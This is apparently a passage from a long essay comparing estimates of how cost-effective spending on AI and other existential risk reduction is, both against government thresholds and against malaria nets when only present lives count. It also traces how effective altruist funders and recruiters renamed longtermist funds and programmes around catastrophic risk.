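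Health economists often use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY) instead, which is one year of life weighted by how good that year is. At $100,000 per QALY, the 0.1-point reduction is worth about $412 billion, barely more than the $400 billion ceiling. Excluding Americans not yet born lowers that to about $330 billion, which is less than the ceiling and only slightly more than the itemised total. Using the older American threshold of $50,000 would also halve the benefit. Shulman and Thornley reply that nobody has updated that threshold for inflation and rising incomes since the 1990s, and that many individual parts of the programme would still pass it. But on the cautious estimate of risk reduction, the benefits of the whole programme comfortably exceed its cost only at the dollar values regulators use.

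### Jones's estimates for AI alone

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) asked what share of national income should go to reducing the risk from AI, given that someone will develop it. He started from the response to COVID-19, which had a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent and led Americans to give up nearly 4 percent of GDP through reduced economic activity. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than GDP per person, about $85,000. Spread over twenty years, the $100,000 comes to somewhat more than 5 percent of income a year, which would be worth spending if the money could remove the whole risk.

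To allow for money that removes only part of it, Jones built a model of one typical person who divides income between consumption, *c*, and spending on safety, *x*. At the end of a period of about ten years there is a single chance of extinction, δ(*x*), which falls as spending rises. The person chooses *x* to make this sum as large as possible:

u(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) β*V*

Here u(*c*) is the benefit of consuming now, *V* is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts it because it comes later. The sum does not include future generations. Spending is at its best level when the benefit lost by consuming one dollar less equals the value gained in expected life. Each dollar given up reduces the benefit of consumption by more than the one before, so the model does not assume that people would keep paying at the same rate for larger and larger reductions in risk.

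In his baseline, Jones assumes that the risk is 1 percent without any spending and that money can remove at most half of it. He also assumes that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, and that the average remaining life is worth $10 million today, or about 180 years of consumption. He calculated that the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The best share was 8.3 percent of GDP when he valued a life at $5 million, 20.2 percent when he valued it at $15 million, and 5.9 percent when he assumed that only a fifth of the risk was removable.

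He also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk anywhere from 0 to 2 percent. Spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent, mostly where the risk was low and money did little to reduce it.

The model's results are much too high for its inputs. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The equations appear to include ten years of spending in the fall in risk but only one year of lost consumption in the cost. With all ten years of cost included, the best choice at the baseline is to spend nothing, because even the first dollars return less than they cost. The simulations use the same equations, so their results are also too high.

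Spending becomes worthwhile again if the risk is higher. Most AI researchers in the 2023 survey put the risk at 5 percent or more. At 5 percent, with the other baseline assumptions unchanged, the corrected equation gives spending of about 8 percent of GDP a year. Jones's general point, that people who care only about their own lives could have reason to spend a great deal, therefore holds if the risk is several percent. At 1 percent, it holds only if spending reduces risk more effectively than he assumed.

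### How far money would reduce the risk

Both calculations depend on the effect of spending, which nobody has measured. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that a full defence of their figure would not fit in a chapter. Instead, they ask readers to imagine a very large set of worlds that differ in everything we are unsure about, with each possibility appearing in proportion to how likely it is given the evidence. They claim that the programme would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of these worlds, which they consider a low bar.

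The thought experiment makes the claim easier to picture but adds no evidence. The claim is easier to judge when the reduction is expressed as a share of the risk. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points would prevent about one in 18 of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen this decade, and their preferred 0.5 points would prevent more than one in four. The smaller reduction seems believable for a programme that would greatly increase spending on pandemic defence. The larger one is ambitious for one government, particularly when experts disagree about which measures would make nuclear war less likely.

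On the most cautious assumptions, counting only Americans now alive, the programme breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.08 percentage points. That leaves little room for error, but most of the money is for pandemics, and Shulman and Thornley have a separate argument for that part which doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented event. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Lowering their yearly chance from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures cost.

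AI safety has no such record, but it accounts for a much smaller share of the total cost. On the same cautious assumptions, spending $10 billion on it would break even if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about 0.002 percentage points, or 1 in 50,000. The spending could still fail to break even if it had no effect or sped up dangerous research.

The two papers disagree sharply about how much each dollar reduces risk. Shulman and Thornley's estimate of 0.1 points for $400 billion is roughly 20 times as much risk reduction per dollar as Jones's baseline gives for the first dollars spent. Only part of the gap is explained by their estimate covering three kinds of disaster while his covers AI alone. Jones made his guess by imagining a whole year's GDP spent on one problem. Shulman and Thornley were considering a field that received less than $100 million a year for reducing catastrophic risk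 from AI, where the best projects may still have lacked funding, so the first few billion dollars could be an excellent investment even if spending several percent of GDP would be a waste.

Todd made a similar guess about declining returns. He thought the first one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk might cost $10 billion, and the next $100 billion or more. If each point is worth $16.5 trillion, both would easily pass a government's cost-benefit test. The higher cost matters much more to a donor who could give the money to a good health charity instead.

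### What longtermists should ask of governments

Shulman and Thornley write largely for longtermists, and they advise them not to ask governments for a longtermist policy. They think the argument from future generations would demand too much of governments. If the absence of those generations would be an overwhelming loss, a government should accept huge sacrifices now for a tiny reduction in existential risk. It could pay researchers high salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents never leave and train to restart civilisation. To fund this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care. They argue that voters would remove any government that tried, and that there are clear moral objections to imposing such a policy on them.

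Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, people pay little more for a policy than its benefit is worth to them. American agencies have had to use it for major regulations since the Reagan administration, and courts have struck down rules that ignored its results. Longtermists would only be asking officials to apply a familiar test to neglected risks.

Shulman and Thornley also claim that this policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. They argue that the best projects already pass the cost-benefit test, and that further projects add less because earlier ones have already reduced the risk. For example, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 percent chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1 percent. Safer research might halve the first chance,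 and early detection might halve the second. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point, but adding the other would remove only another quarter of a point.

This is less convincing for AI. If research can make advanced systems safe at modest cost, a cost-benefit policy would fund most of what a longtermist wants. If safety requires holding back AI for many years, the cost-benefit and longtermist policies could differ greatly, because the most important measure would also be one of the most burdensome for people now alive. Shulman and Thornley themselves list the losses from very cautious regulation, including cures that present citizens would miss out on.

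Ord puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war this century at 5 percent, but the chance of a nuclear existential catastrophe at only 0.1 percent. A government protecting its present citizens would therefore give nuclear war a higher priority than a strong longtermist would. With a fixed budget, the longtermist would probably move some money from preventing nuclear war to reducing the risks from AI and pandemics.

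The role left for longtermism is to persuade citizens to pay for measures that do little to benefit them personally. The main example is a refuge where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. It would save few people now living, so it does badly in an ordinary cost-benefit test. But some legal scholars argue that these tests should also count what people would pay to uphold their moral commitments, and there are precedents. For example, the Department of Justice once counted what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If longtermists persuaded Americans to contribute an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

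Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to ask governments only for measures that pass a cost-benefit test, in private lobbying as well as in public, and even after governments have funded everything that passes. They want longtermists to respect their fellow citizens' preferences, and they expect people who fear being made to pay for the far future to shut longtermists out of politics. Cost-benefit tests persuade civil servants more than they persuade voters or politicians, many of whom find them dull or repellent. But campaigners don't have to talk about the value of a statistical life. They can make their case in whatever terms people find convincing, as long as the measures they ask for would pass the test.

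## Eli Lifland's comparison with malaria nets, counting only present lives

A government's cost-benefit test compares a safety measure with whatever else taxpayers would have bought with the money. Donors have already decided to give their money away and can spend it anywhere in the world, so their alternative is the best charity they can find. GiveWell (2021), which looks for the charities that save or improve the most lives per dollar, estimates in figures updated in November 2025 that malaria nets save a life for about $5,500, and that its three other top charities do so for $3,500 to $4,500. A project that saved American lives at $1 million each would easily pass a government test that values a life at $11.8 million, but a donor could save about 180 people with nets for the same $1 million.

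In October 2025, a comment on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) raised this objection to valuing a life at $10 million, the figure in Jones's paper. GiveWell's charities save lives for about 1/2,000 of that amount. *The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety* accepts that the objection applies to its own economic case, which weighs safety only against consumption, and advises donors to fund whatever saves lives at the lowest cost.

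The same applies to careers. Someone who could earn enough to give away $50,000 a year for forty years could pay for nets that save about 360 people. For that person's career in AI safety to do as much for people now living, it would have to lower the chance of everyone dying by about 1 in 22 million. A thousand such careers would together have to lower it by about 0.005 percentage points. Nobody can observe whether such a reduction has happened.

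Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later worked on the AI Futures Project's timelines, attempted the full comparison in August 2022. He had read the posts by Nanda and Alexander and doubted that existential risk would still come first for someone who gave future people no weight.

### Lifland's estimates

Lifland put each cause in terms of the cost of saving one human life, or the equivalent for animals, counting only present lives:

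| Cause | Rough cost per life saved |
|---|---|
| Existential risk in general | $125 to $1,250 |
| AI existential risk | $375 |
| Animal welfare | $450 |
| Biological existential risk | $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 |
| Global health, such as malaria nets | $4,500 |

The AI figure comes from four steps:

1. According to 80,000 Hours, another $100 million a year would reduce AI risk by 1 percent. Lifland assumed 30 years of spending, or $3 billion.
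2. Ord's 10 percent risk, applied to 8 billion people, gives 800 million expected deaths.
3. A 1 percent cut in that risk prevents 8 million of them.
4. $3 billion divided by 8 million is $375.

Lifland could not tell whether 80,000 Hours meant 1 percent of the existing risk or a full percentage point. He chose the first reading because he thought it more reasonable. The second would have made the cost about $38.

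The other estimates are no firmer. For biological risk, Lifland started from a paper that put the cost of a 1 percent cut in the risk at $250 billion, or $104,167 a life. Because the paper called its estimate conservative, he considered figures 10 to 100 times lower and chose the lowest. For nuclear war, he divided the same $250 billion by only ten. Dividing it by a hundred, as he did for biological risk, would have made preventing nuclear war the cheapest cause in the table, at $125 a life instead of $1,250. But he also assumed a 40 percent chance of nuclear war this century and 5 billion deaths. If he had kept the division by ten and used Ord's 5 percent chance of a full-scale war, the cost would have risen from $1,250 to $10,000 a life.

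The animal figure assumes that the best animal charities do ten times as much good as malaria nets. That ratio depends almost entirely on how much weight a chicken's suffering is given relative to a person's. One commenter, who gave chickens twice the moral weight of humans, had estimated that campaigns for better treatment of hens do 10,000 times as much good as GiveWell's charities.

All of these inputs date from 2022. Replacing $4,500 with GiveWell's newer $5,500 for nets raises the advantage of AI safety from 12 times to about 15. There is no comparable update for the AI safety inputs. In September 2025 a commenter replying to the forum question *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* wrote that anyone making such an estimate would have to invent numbers for very uncertain inputs, that readers would disagree about those numbers, and that changing them would radically change the result. The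 only cost-effectiveness models the commenter could point to were from 2021.

### "Suspicious convergence"

On these numbers AI safety is 12 times better than malaria nets, but Lifland did not conclude that it was the better choice. He thought the estimates were too fragile for a gap of one or even two orders of magnitude to show which was better, and called the causes approximately equal. Anyone who gives existential risk *strong* priority over global health, animal welfare and nuclear war may therefore need to care about future people, or to defend contested claims about how far money reduces the risk and how much animals matter.

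He also distrusted how the argument had developed. Longtermists had first prioritized AI risk because of its effect on future people, and now said it should come first even if those people weren't counted. Lifland called this suspicious convergence and summed up the newer claim as "Don't care about future people at all? Work on X anyway!" People who have already chosen a cause have a motive to find that every moral view supports it. He similarly discounted the more optimistic estimates he heard from people working on AI risk, because believing their work is effective helps them keep going.

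The suspicion is a reason to check the arithmetic, but it does not prove the arithmetic wrong. People with different moral views can support the same action for different reasons. For example, a government with no special interest in the far future may pay for pandemic defence, which people concerned about the far future also support.

Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funded most of Open Philanthropy's grants, objected that if AI safety was 4 to 20 times as cost-effective as nets without counting future people, this was hardly a strong argument that future people had to be counted. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI at Open Philanthropy, agreed that this followed from Lifland's numbers. But he thought that, given the projects available to fund, money reduced AI risk substantially less than the 80,000 Hours figure implied. If it reduced risk 15 times less, AI safety would no longer be more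 cost-effective than nets at the newer price.

### A funding threshold and falling returns

Lifland took the figures in the table's first row from a proposed fund that aimed to lower existential risk by 0.01 percentage points for every $100 million to $1 billion it spent. Dividing those sums by 0.01 percent of 8 billion people gives $125 to $1,250 per life. But Joshua TM, who helped lead biosecurity grantmaking at the organisation Effective Giving, pointed out that the fund's target reflected how much donors should be *willing* to pay. A proposal that GiveWell fund only charities that save a life for $500 would not show that any such charity existed. He also thought the target already took future lives into account.

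The fund's proposer replied that the fund could still save present lives more cheaply than global health does. Evaluators had picked health charities from those with solid evidence, while funders of existential risk work had been willing to accept far more uncertainty for a higher expected payoff. But the proposer conceded that some of the fund's favoured projects would help civilisation recover after a disaster, which saves few people now living. They also admitted that many of the numbers had come from "an afternoon of relatively clear thinking" and a few more days of discussion, whereas GiveWell's had taken years. According to GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, many high-quality studies have found that nets save lives.

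A further correction is to use the cost of saving a life with the next dollar instead of the average cost. In GiveWell's imaginary example of a net distribution in Nigeria, the first $1 million goes to the areas with the most malaria and saves 200 people, at $5,000 each. The next $2 million goes to areas with less malaria and saves 250, at $8,000 each. A donor who gives after the first million therefore pays $8,000 per life saved, even though the average is lower.

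Benjamin Todd applied the same reasoning to existential risk in his 2021 newsletter, which also contained the government calculation. He wrote that lowering the risk by one percentage point for less than $234 billion would save lives more cheaply than GiveWell's top charities. The threshold is 1 percent of 7.8 billion people multiplied by about $3,000 a life. At $5,500 a life and 8 billion people, it would be $440 billion.

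Todd guessed that the first percentage point would cost $10 billion and the second $100 billion or more. At those prices, the first would save lives more than 20 times as cheaply as the charities, and the second about twice as cheaply at best. He expected returns to keep falling at roughly this rate. If each point costs ten times as much as the one before, the third costs $1 trillion, or $12,500 a life, and a donor should switch to nets well before paying for it.

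When Todd wrote, the main existential risks received less than $300 million a year, so the cheap projects were still available. But he expected total spending over the coming decades to exceed $100 billion, and a donor adding to that total might get only a tenth or a hundredth of the return on the first billion. He concluded that someone who ignored the future could easily prefer malaria nets. Existential risk would clearly come first only for someone who valued future generations at least 10 to 100 times as much as the present one, which longtermists would still consider a very small weight.

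Lifland was less sure that the early money had been well spent. AI safety had no settled methods, so there might have been no easy projects to fund first. He also thought it unclear whether past work other than recruiting had done more good than harm.

### How many present people a later catastrophe would kill

Lifland multiplied Ord's estimate of the risk for the whole century by the number of people alive in 2022. One commenter noted that many of them would be old or dead by the time of a later catastrophe. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. The next table starts from 8 billion people with an average of 40 years left to live and, for simplicity, treats all 62 million yearly deaths as deaths of people alive in 2026.

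| Year of the catastrophe | People from 2026 still alive | Years of life they would lose | Share of the loss in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8.0 billion | 320 billion | 100% |
| 2031 | 7.7 billion | 281 billion | 88% |
| 2036 | 7.4 billion | 243 billion | 76% |
| 2050 | 6.5 billion | 146 billion | 46% |

The loss shrinks faster than the number of people because the survivors also have fewer years left to live. Delaying the catastrophe by one year reduces the loss by nearly 8 billion years of life, though only 62 million people die in that time.

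Short timelines restore most of the spending's value. If Lifland's $3 billion still lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, preventing a catastrophe in 2031 costs about $11 per year of life saved, and preventing one in 2050 costs about $21. A malaria net that saves a small child with 60 years ahead costs about $92 per year at GiveWell's newer price. Per dollar, AI safety therefore saves about nine times as many years of life as nets with the early date, and between four and five times as many with the late one. Both ratios are lower than the ratio of 15 for lives saved, because the average person killed in a catastrophe would have fewer years left than a child under five.

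The possibility of a catastrophe soon also makes nets less valuable, since a child saved from malaria might die in it. One forum commenter argued that if extinction is five years away, each life saved is worth an eighth of what GiveWell assumes. That holds only if extinction is certain; with a 10 percent chance of it in 2031, the child's expected remaining life falls from 60 years to 54.5.

Counting only people who already exist also excludes much of the good that other causes do. Most of the lives that malaria nets save are those of young children, so a student who plans to start donating after a long degree would mostly be helping children who have not been born yet. Farmed chickens live between 40 days and two years, so a ban on cages usually benefits the next flock. A strict version of the view that extends to animals would remove most of the value behind Lifland's $450 figure. Few people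 would accept all of this, and some person-affecting views avoid it by also counting anyone who will exist whatever we do.

### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander answered that hardly anyone chooses a cause this way. In Lifland's figures, animal welfare was the only present-focused cause that came close to AI safety. Alexander wrote that if ordinary people had to choose between preventing the death of everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages, the number of quality-adjusted life years would not affect their answer. Effective altruists did not follow such figures either, since they were spending more on global health than on AI and animals combined. He also thought that a perfectly consistent philosopher would face many equally awkward questions before getting to longtermism. For example, someone who gave moral weight to animals might think human extinction much less bad because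 it would end factory farming.

Alexander said his longtermism amounted to a feeling that extinction would be extra bad, even compared with many billions of deaths. Lifland agreed that the figures should not determine the whole movement's budget. But he wanted people who devoted their careers to the problem to have coherent reasons for doing so, and he thought it somewhat dishonest to tell them that the future made no difference if it was a large part of why the speaker cared. A recruiter could avoid this dishonesty by saying openly that extinction seems extra bad.

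Lifland and Alexander were partly discussing different decisions. Alexander's example explains why a voter would want more spent on preventing a disaster, which requires no comparison with malaria nets. A donor with $10,000 does have to make that comparison, and the fear of dying is little help because the donation will not noticeably change the donor's own chance of survival.

### Lewis's $9,200 and Thornley's $9,000

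Four years before Lifland, Lewis (2018) reached a much less favourable result in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*. He calculated that 7.6 billion people with an average of 32.5 years left would lose 247 billion years of life in an extinction. He assumed that the risk of extinction was 1 percent over the century, spread evenly, and that $1 billion a year would cut each year's risk by a hundredth. His estimates averaged $9,200 per year of life saved, with a range of $1,500 to $26,000.

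That is the price per *year* of life, which at 32.5 years each comes to about $300,000 a life. However, it is an average that gives a lot of weight to the most pessimistic combinations of inputs. Lewis also reported that $1 billion would save an expected 330,000 years of life, or about $3,000 a year and roughly $100,000 a life. A donor who wants to save as many years as possible in expectation should use this lower figure, but nets are far cheaper even by that measure. Lewis thought reducing existential risk was still a good buy compared with extra health spending in rich countries, but probably not the best one, and said that "we should be suspicious if it were".

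Thornley later took a similar position. In a comment on *Talking about longtermism isn't very important*, a post written after the essay collection containing his chapter with Shulman was published, he said that their more optimistic calculation came to about $9,000 per present life. The same money would save about two people from malaria. He concluded that concern for future people does decide whether existential risk should come first. The $9,000 seems to follow from Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion programme, their preferred risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points and a world population of just under 9 billion. Those numbers give $8,900 per life if a catastrophe kills everyone, and $16,000 if it kills only 5 billion, the minimum in their definition.

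Another commenter thought this was clearly wrong, arguing that even if it took a new Manhattan Project, costing $26 billion in today's money, to reduce existential risk by "a mere 1%", the cost would be $325 per life saved. That figure is correct if 1% means one percentage point, which would save 80 million of 8 billion people. If it means 1% of a 10% risk, the project would save 8 million people at $3,250 each, not much less than GiveWell's charities spend to save a life.

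Nearly all of the gap between these estimates comes from their different figures for the cost of lowering the risk by one percentage point. The table converts each estimate to that cost and divides it by 80 million lives.

| Estimate | Cost of one percentage point | Cost per present life |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, first point | $10 billion | $125 |
| Manhattan Project comment | $26 billion | $325 |
| Lifland, AI | $30 billion | $375 |
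| Todd, second point | $100 billion or more | $1,250 or more |
| Shulman and Thornley, preferred estimate | $800 billion | $10,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley, cautious estimate | $4 trillion | $50,000 |
| Lewis | about $7.7 trillion | about $96,000 |

The number of people at stake hardly varies between the sources, but the cost of a percentage point varies by a factor of more than 700. Lewis's figure is about 250 times Lifland's. A factor of ten in that difference comes from the size of the risk, since a 1 percent cut in a 10 percent risk prevents ten times as many deaths as the same cut in a 1 percent risk. The rest comes mostly from the cost of the cut, which Lifland put at $3 billion in total and Lewis at $1 billion for every year of the century. Shulman and Thornley's figures are for a programme mostly about pandemics, so they are of little use for estimating the cost of AI safety alone.

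One reply to *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* shows how widely this input can vary. Its author had helped build a model with 245 billion quality-adjusted life years at stake, almost the same as Lewis's total, and had estimated a cost of about £2 for each. The model assumed that 10,000 researchers working for ten years would lower the risk by one percentage point, a figure the author admitted was "pulled from the air".

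For a donor who counts only present lives, AI safety beats malaria nets, at $5,500 per life saved, if an extra $1 billion lowers the chance of everyone dying soon by more than about 1 in 44,000. Lifland's AI estimate implies a reduction of about 1 in 3,000, which favours AI safety, while Lewis's implies about 1 in 770,000, which favours nets. *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* called Shulman and Thornley's figure for risk reduction "pretty vibes-based". Thornley replied that any such calculation has to be a little vibes-based, because there is so little evidence about how far a project lowers the risk.

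## How funders and recruiters moved from longtermism to catastrophic risk

Lewis, Lifland and Thornley could not settle whether someone who counts only people alive today should pay for AI safety or for malaria nets. Meanwhile, the organisations that fund AI safety and recruit people to it had begun to change the reasons they gave in public. In 2022, several still had teams or funds named after longtermism or the long-term future. By the end of 2023, three of the best known had renamed them after catastrophic risk or emerging technology.

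### Zabel's memo

Claire Zabel led the team at Open Philanthropy that funded longtermist recruiting within effective altruism. In July 2022 she wrote a memo for people going to a retreat, and in June 2023 she published it, lightly edited, as *EA and Longtermism*. She thought effective altruists who put existential risk first should recruit by talking less about effective altruism and longtermism and more about existential risk and the technologies that might soon cause it. This was her own view, not Open Philanthropy's.

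Many of these people had been "EA-first", in Zabel's phrase. They wanted to help others as much as they could, then came across arguments about the far future, which led them to work on AI or pandemics. By 2022 many of them worried mainly about a catastrophe in the near future. Zabel asked what they would do if they forgot how they had come to this work and then saw the arguments for imminent risk. She doubted that they would recruit others by teaching them effective altruism first and longtermism second. It would be simpler to convince people that the danger is large and close, because that belief already gives them a reason to act.

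She worried about the people this route was losing. Some find effective altruism too utilitarian, too philosophical, or just not to their taste. They might agree with the ideas but then do something they find more exciting. The word "longtermism" also suggests sustainability and distant problems, which is misleading if the danger is imminent. She preferred to say that "you and your loved ones might literally die" because a small group of people is being reckless with technology, and that trying to prevent this is good and noble.

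Nanda and Alexander had made much the same case for a simpler argument. Zabel was more interested in people whose motives had nothing to do with effective altruism. She pointed out that such people already do much of the good in global health and farm animal welfare, and she expected they could do a lot about existential risk too.

She thought the case would have looked much weaker ten years earlier. Since then AI had advanced quickly, more credible people had argued that it was dangerous, and COVID-19 had made man-made pandemics easier to take seriously. If timelines became very short, she expected the older longtermist argument to look convoluted and out of touch.

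Zabel also had practical reasons. Some effective altruists want to discuss insect sentience freely, while others need to look respectable to the US government, and they get in each other's way. Some who worked on global health or animal welfare felt that the longtermists were damaging their reputation. She was also uneasy about introducing newcomers to effective altruism in general when the recruiters expected them to end up in something more specific.

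Zabel thought the strongest counterargument came from the field's own history. In 2022 she knew of relatively few people working full-time on AI or biosecurity who had been drawn in by the idea of existential risk alone, though this seemed less true by 2023. A surprisingly large share of those doing valuable work had come through effective altruism, even given how much of the recruiting effort had gone into it. The movement's work for the global poor had also produced likeable success stories, and some of her colleagues particularly wanted altruistic people involved with such powerful technology. Others thought recruiters should skip existential risk too and pitch AI safety or biosecurity directly, and Zabel wanted some recruiting of that kind as well.

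She also said she did not think everyone should stop recruiting through effective altruism, or that "longtermism" was a useless word. She accepted that reducing existential risk could conflict with the aims of effective altruists. They might, for example, conclude one day that the welfare of digital minds matters more than preventing misaligned AI, and that the two are in tension. People who had joined only to prevent a catastrophe would then be less help. She thought this risk was worth taking, and asked for a medium-sized shift of effort for a few years.

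Some readers thought the risk was larger than that. One suggested that if effective altruists in the early 2010s had stopped explaining their principles and simply told people that some charities are very effective, the movement might have taken much longer to notice the risks from new technology. Another repeated a point MacAskill had made to Alexander, that people who join only for existential risk may not switch if something else becomes more important. Zabel had already argued in the memo that effective altruists were unlikely to change their minds so much that imminent transformative technology would no longer justify a strong focus, and on AI, the three years since have supported her view.

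### The new names

Three changes followed in 2023:

| What changed its name | Old name | New name |
|---|---|---|
| Zabel's team at Open Philanthropy | Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism) | Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building |
| A cause area at Giving What We Can | Safeguarding the long-term future, or creating a better future | Reducing global catastrophic risks |
| A public fund run by Longview Philanthropy | Longtermism Fund | Emerging Challenges Fund |

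Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building* gives the team's old name but no date for the name change. Barnes (2023) listed the name change in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes* on 27 November, among the shifts he had noticed over roughly the previous six months.

Giving What We Can encourages people to give part of their income to effective charities and advises them on where to give. It explains in *Reducing global catastrophic risks* that it dropped the title "Safeguarding the long-term future" to better reflect what it now recommends. On 27 November 2023 it launched a set of funds for donors and named the one for this area the Risks and Resilience Fund (*GWWC's new recommendations and cause area funds*, 2023).

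The Longtermism Fund kept its original name for the shortest time. Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors, launched it with Giving What We Can in August 2022. *Announcing the Longtermism Fund* presented it as an option for donors who wanted to support longtermist work. The fund still used that name in its August 2023 grants report, but it had become the Emerging Challenges Fund by November, when Townsend (2023) assessed it for Giving What We Can in *Evaluation report*.

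Two of the three chose the term "global catastrophic risks", which is broader than Zabel's "existential risk" because it includes disasters that humanity recovers from. The third did not adopt Zabel's term either. An organisation can adopt the broader term without changing any of its grants. Giving What We Can also kept some of the old language. It still described the Emerging Challenges Fund as a way to safeguard the long-term future of humanity. It also still told donors that catastrophic risks are largest in scale when they consider future generations, and that anyone who gives future people less weight might be less interested in the whole area.

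### How the same organisations describe their work in 2026

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In *Big news from Open Philanthropy Coefficient Giving today*, an announcement to effective altruists, it said its relationship with the movement had not changed. It split the work of Zabel's old programme between two funds and kept the same staff. Zabel is now one of the AI fund's leaders.

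Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* makes the case for the fund it describes without mentioning future generations. It says there is a strong possibility that AI will soon outperform humans in nearly all cognitive domains, and that many experts think misuse, loss of control or drastic social change could endanger human civilisation. One of the fund's four kinds of grant is for projects that would be especially useful if transformative AI arrives soon. The other fund covers catastrophic risks more generally, and *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* lists strengthening the effective altruism movement among that fund's purposes.

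80,000 Hours, which once taught many of its readers the argument from future generations, moved in the same direction. In March 2025 it announced that it would focus on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. One reason it gave was that it now expected AGI sooner.

Two public funds that had begun with longtermist names closed in 2026, for reasons that had little to do with moral philosophy. The larger, the Long-Term Future Fund, had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), its lead manager wrote that many other funders now supported AI safety, that the managers had other work they thought more valuable, and that the grants he was most excited about often created legal difficulties. He did not pass the fund's name to a new team because he thought a new team should earn its own reputation.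 The fund's remit had been broadly longtermist, but for several years most of its grants had gone to AI risk.

Its successor is the Transformative AI Fund. In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, Lundin (2026) wrote that the fund's main purpose was to reduce global catastrophic risks through AI safety and governance. He expected only a small minority of grants to go to subjects that matter more to longtermists, such as flourishing futures and digital sentience.

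The other was the former Longtermism Fund. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* reports that the fund raised money from more than 2,000 donors and granted more than $3.5 million before Longview decided to focus on advising major donors. Giving What We Can had relied on both funds to spend its donors' money on catastrophic risk. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* says that Giving What We Can will keep its own fund open, for donors with a wide range of worldviews, while it looks for replacements.

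### Why the names changed

Barnes guessed that the 2023 changes were almost entirely about public relations. The movement had reason to worry about its image. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had become one of the movement's biggest funders, collapsed in November 2022, and its charitable arm had committed $15 million to Longview (Crary, *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, 2023).

Nanda, Alexander and Zabel had all written about the idea before the collapse, so it cannot have started there, but the collapse may well explain why organisations acted on the idea in 2023. Even then, it was far from obvious that the new wording would be more popular. David Moss, who studies public attitudes to effective altruism, replied to Barnes that he knew of no research that had directly tested this.

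Shorter timelines explain more of what happened afterwards. Zabel told Barnes in a reply that shorter timelines had moved her substantially towards "global catastrophic risk" and away from "longtermism", because many recruiters now mostly wanted to talk to people about AI or other catastrophes. A group that expects the danger within ten years has less need for a term about the distant future, whatever its members think of that future.

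Some of the people involved also fear for the people around them. In April 2026 George Rosenfeld, Coefficient Giving's deputy director for global catastrophic risks, wrote to his family and friends about where he thought AI was heading. Rosenfeld (2026), in *A personal letter on transformative AI*, told other effective altruists that he had worked on AI risk for a couple of years but had begun to feel only in the last few months that transformative AI was likely and could come very soon. At Passover he found it hard to have normal conversations with people he loved without mentioning it. His employer published the letter in May to encourage more conversations about transformative AI, but he wrote it for his family and friends, which is evidence against the idea that talk of present danger is only for show. He had chosen his job before he felt this fear. Surveys of researchers give a better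 idea of how common each motive is.

### "Somewhat deceptive"

Barnes accepted that the new language probably brought more people and money to work that longtermists want done, but he still objected to it. He wrote that if you want people to do something for one reason, you shouldn't sell it to them for another without saying so, and that changing the message for marketing while your motives stay the same "feels somewhat deceptive". He also found it disorienting that a community which had promoted *What We Owe the Future* so hard in 2022 had almost disowned the word "longtermism" a year later, with hardly anyone acknowledging or explaining the change.

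He worried partly that the danger to people alive today might not be reason enough to put AI first. He guessed, without checking the numbers, that reducing the suffering of farmed animals does more for those alive today than trying to prevent an AI catastrophe. If so, only longtermism justifies putting AI first, and recruiters who leave it out are giving people a poor argument. If longtermism then turned out to be false, impartial altruists ought to switch to causes that help the present generation, but people who had never learned to compare causes wouldn't switch.

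He thought the new label would also crowd out longtermist work that has nothing to do with catastrophes. If preventing extinction secured a future with only 1 percent of its potential value, there would be 99 times as much to gain by improving that future as by securing it. And a label that covers all global catastrophes blurs Parfit's distinction between a disaster that kills 99 percent of people and one that kills everyone.

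Zabel replied that for her this was not mostly about public relations, and offered her draft from the summer of 2022 as evidence. She said that recruiters had often already been focused on AI or other catastrophic risks but, for historical reasons, had kept using terms that described their interests less well. Those recruiters were being more honest when they used the new language. Her reply does not cover people who still care mainly about future generations but have stopped saying so.

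Michael Townsend, the Giving What We Can researcher, said he found longtermism very compelling and was disappointed to see people moving away from it. He agreed with Barnes that the move affected priorities, but denied that his organisation had renamed its cause area for the sake of its image. He said it wanted a term that would cover donors with different reasons for supporting the same work. Some give to protect future generations, while others think a catastrophe in the next few decades is likely enough, and preventable enough, that supporting this work is the best way to help people alive today.

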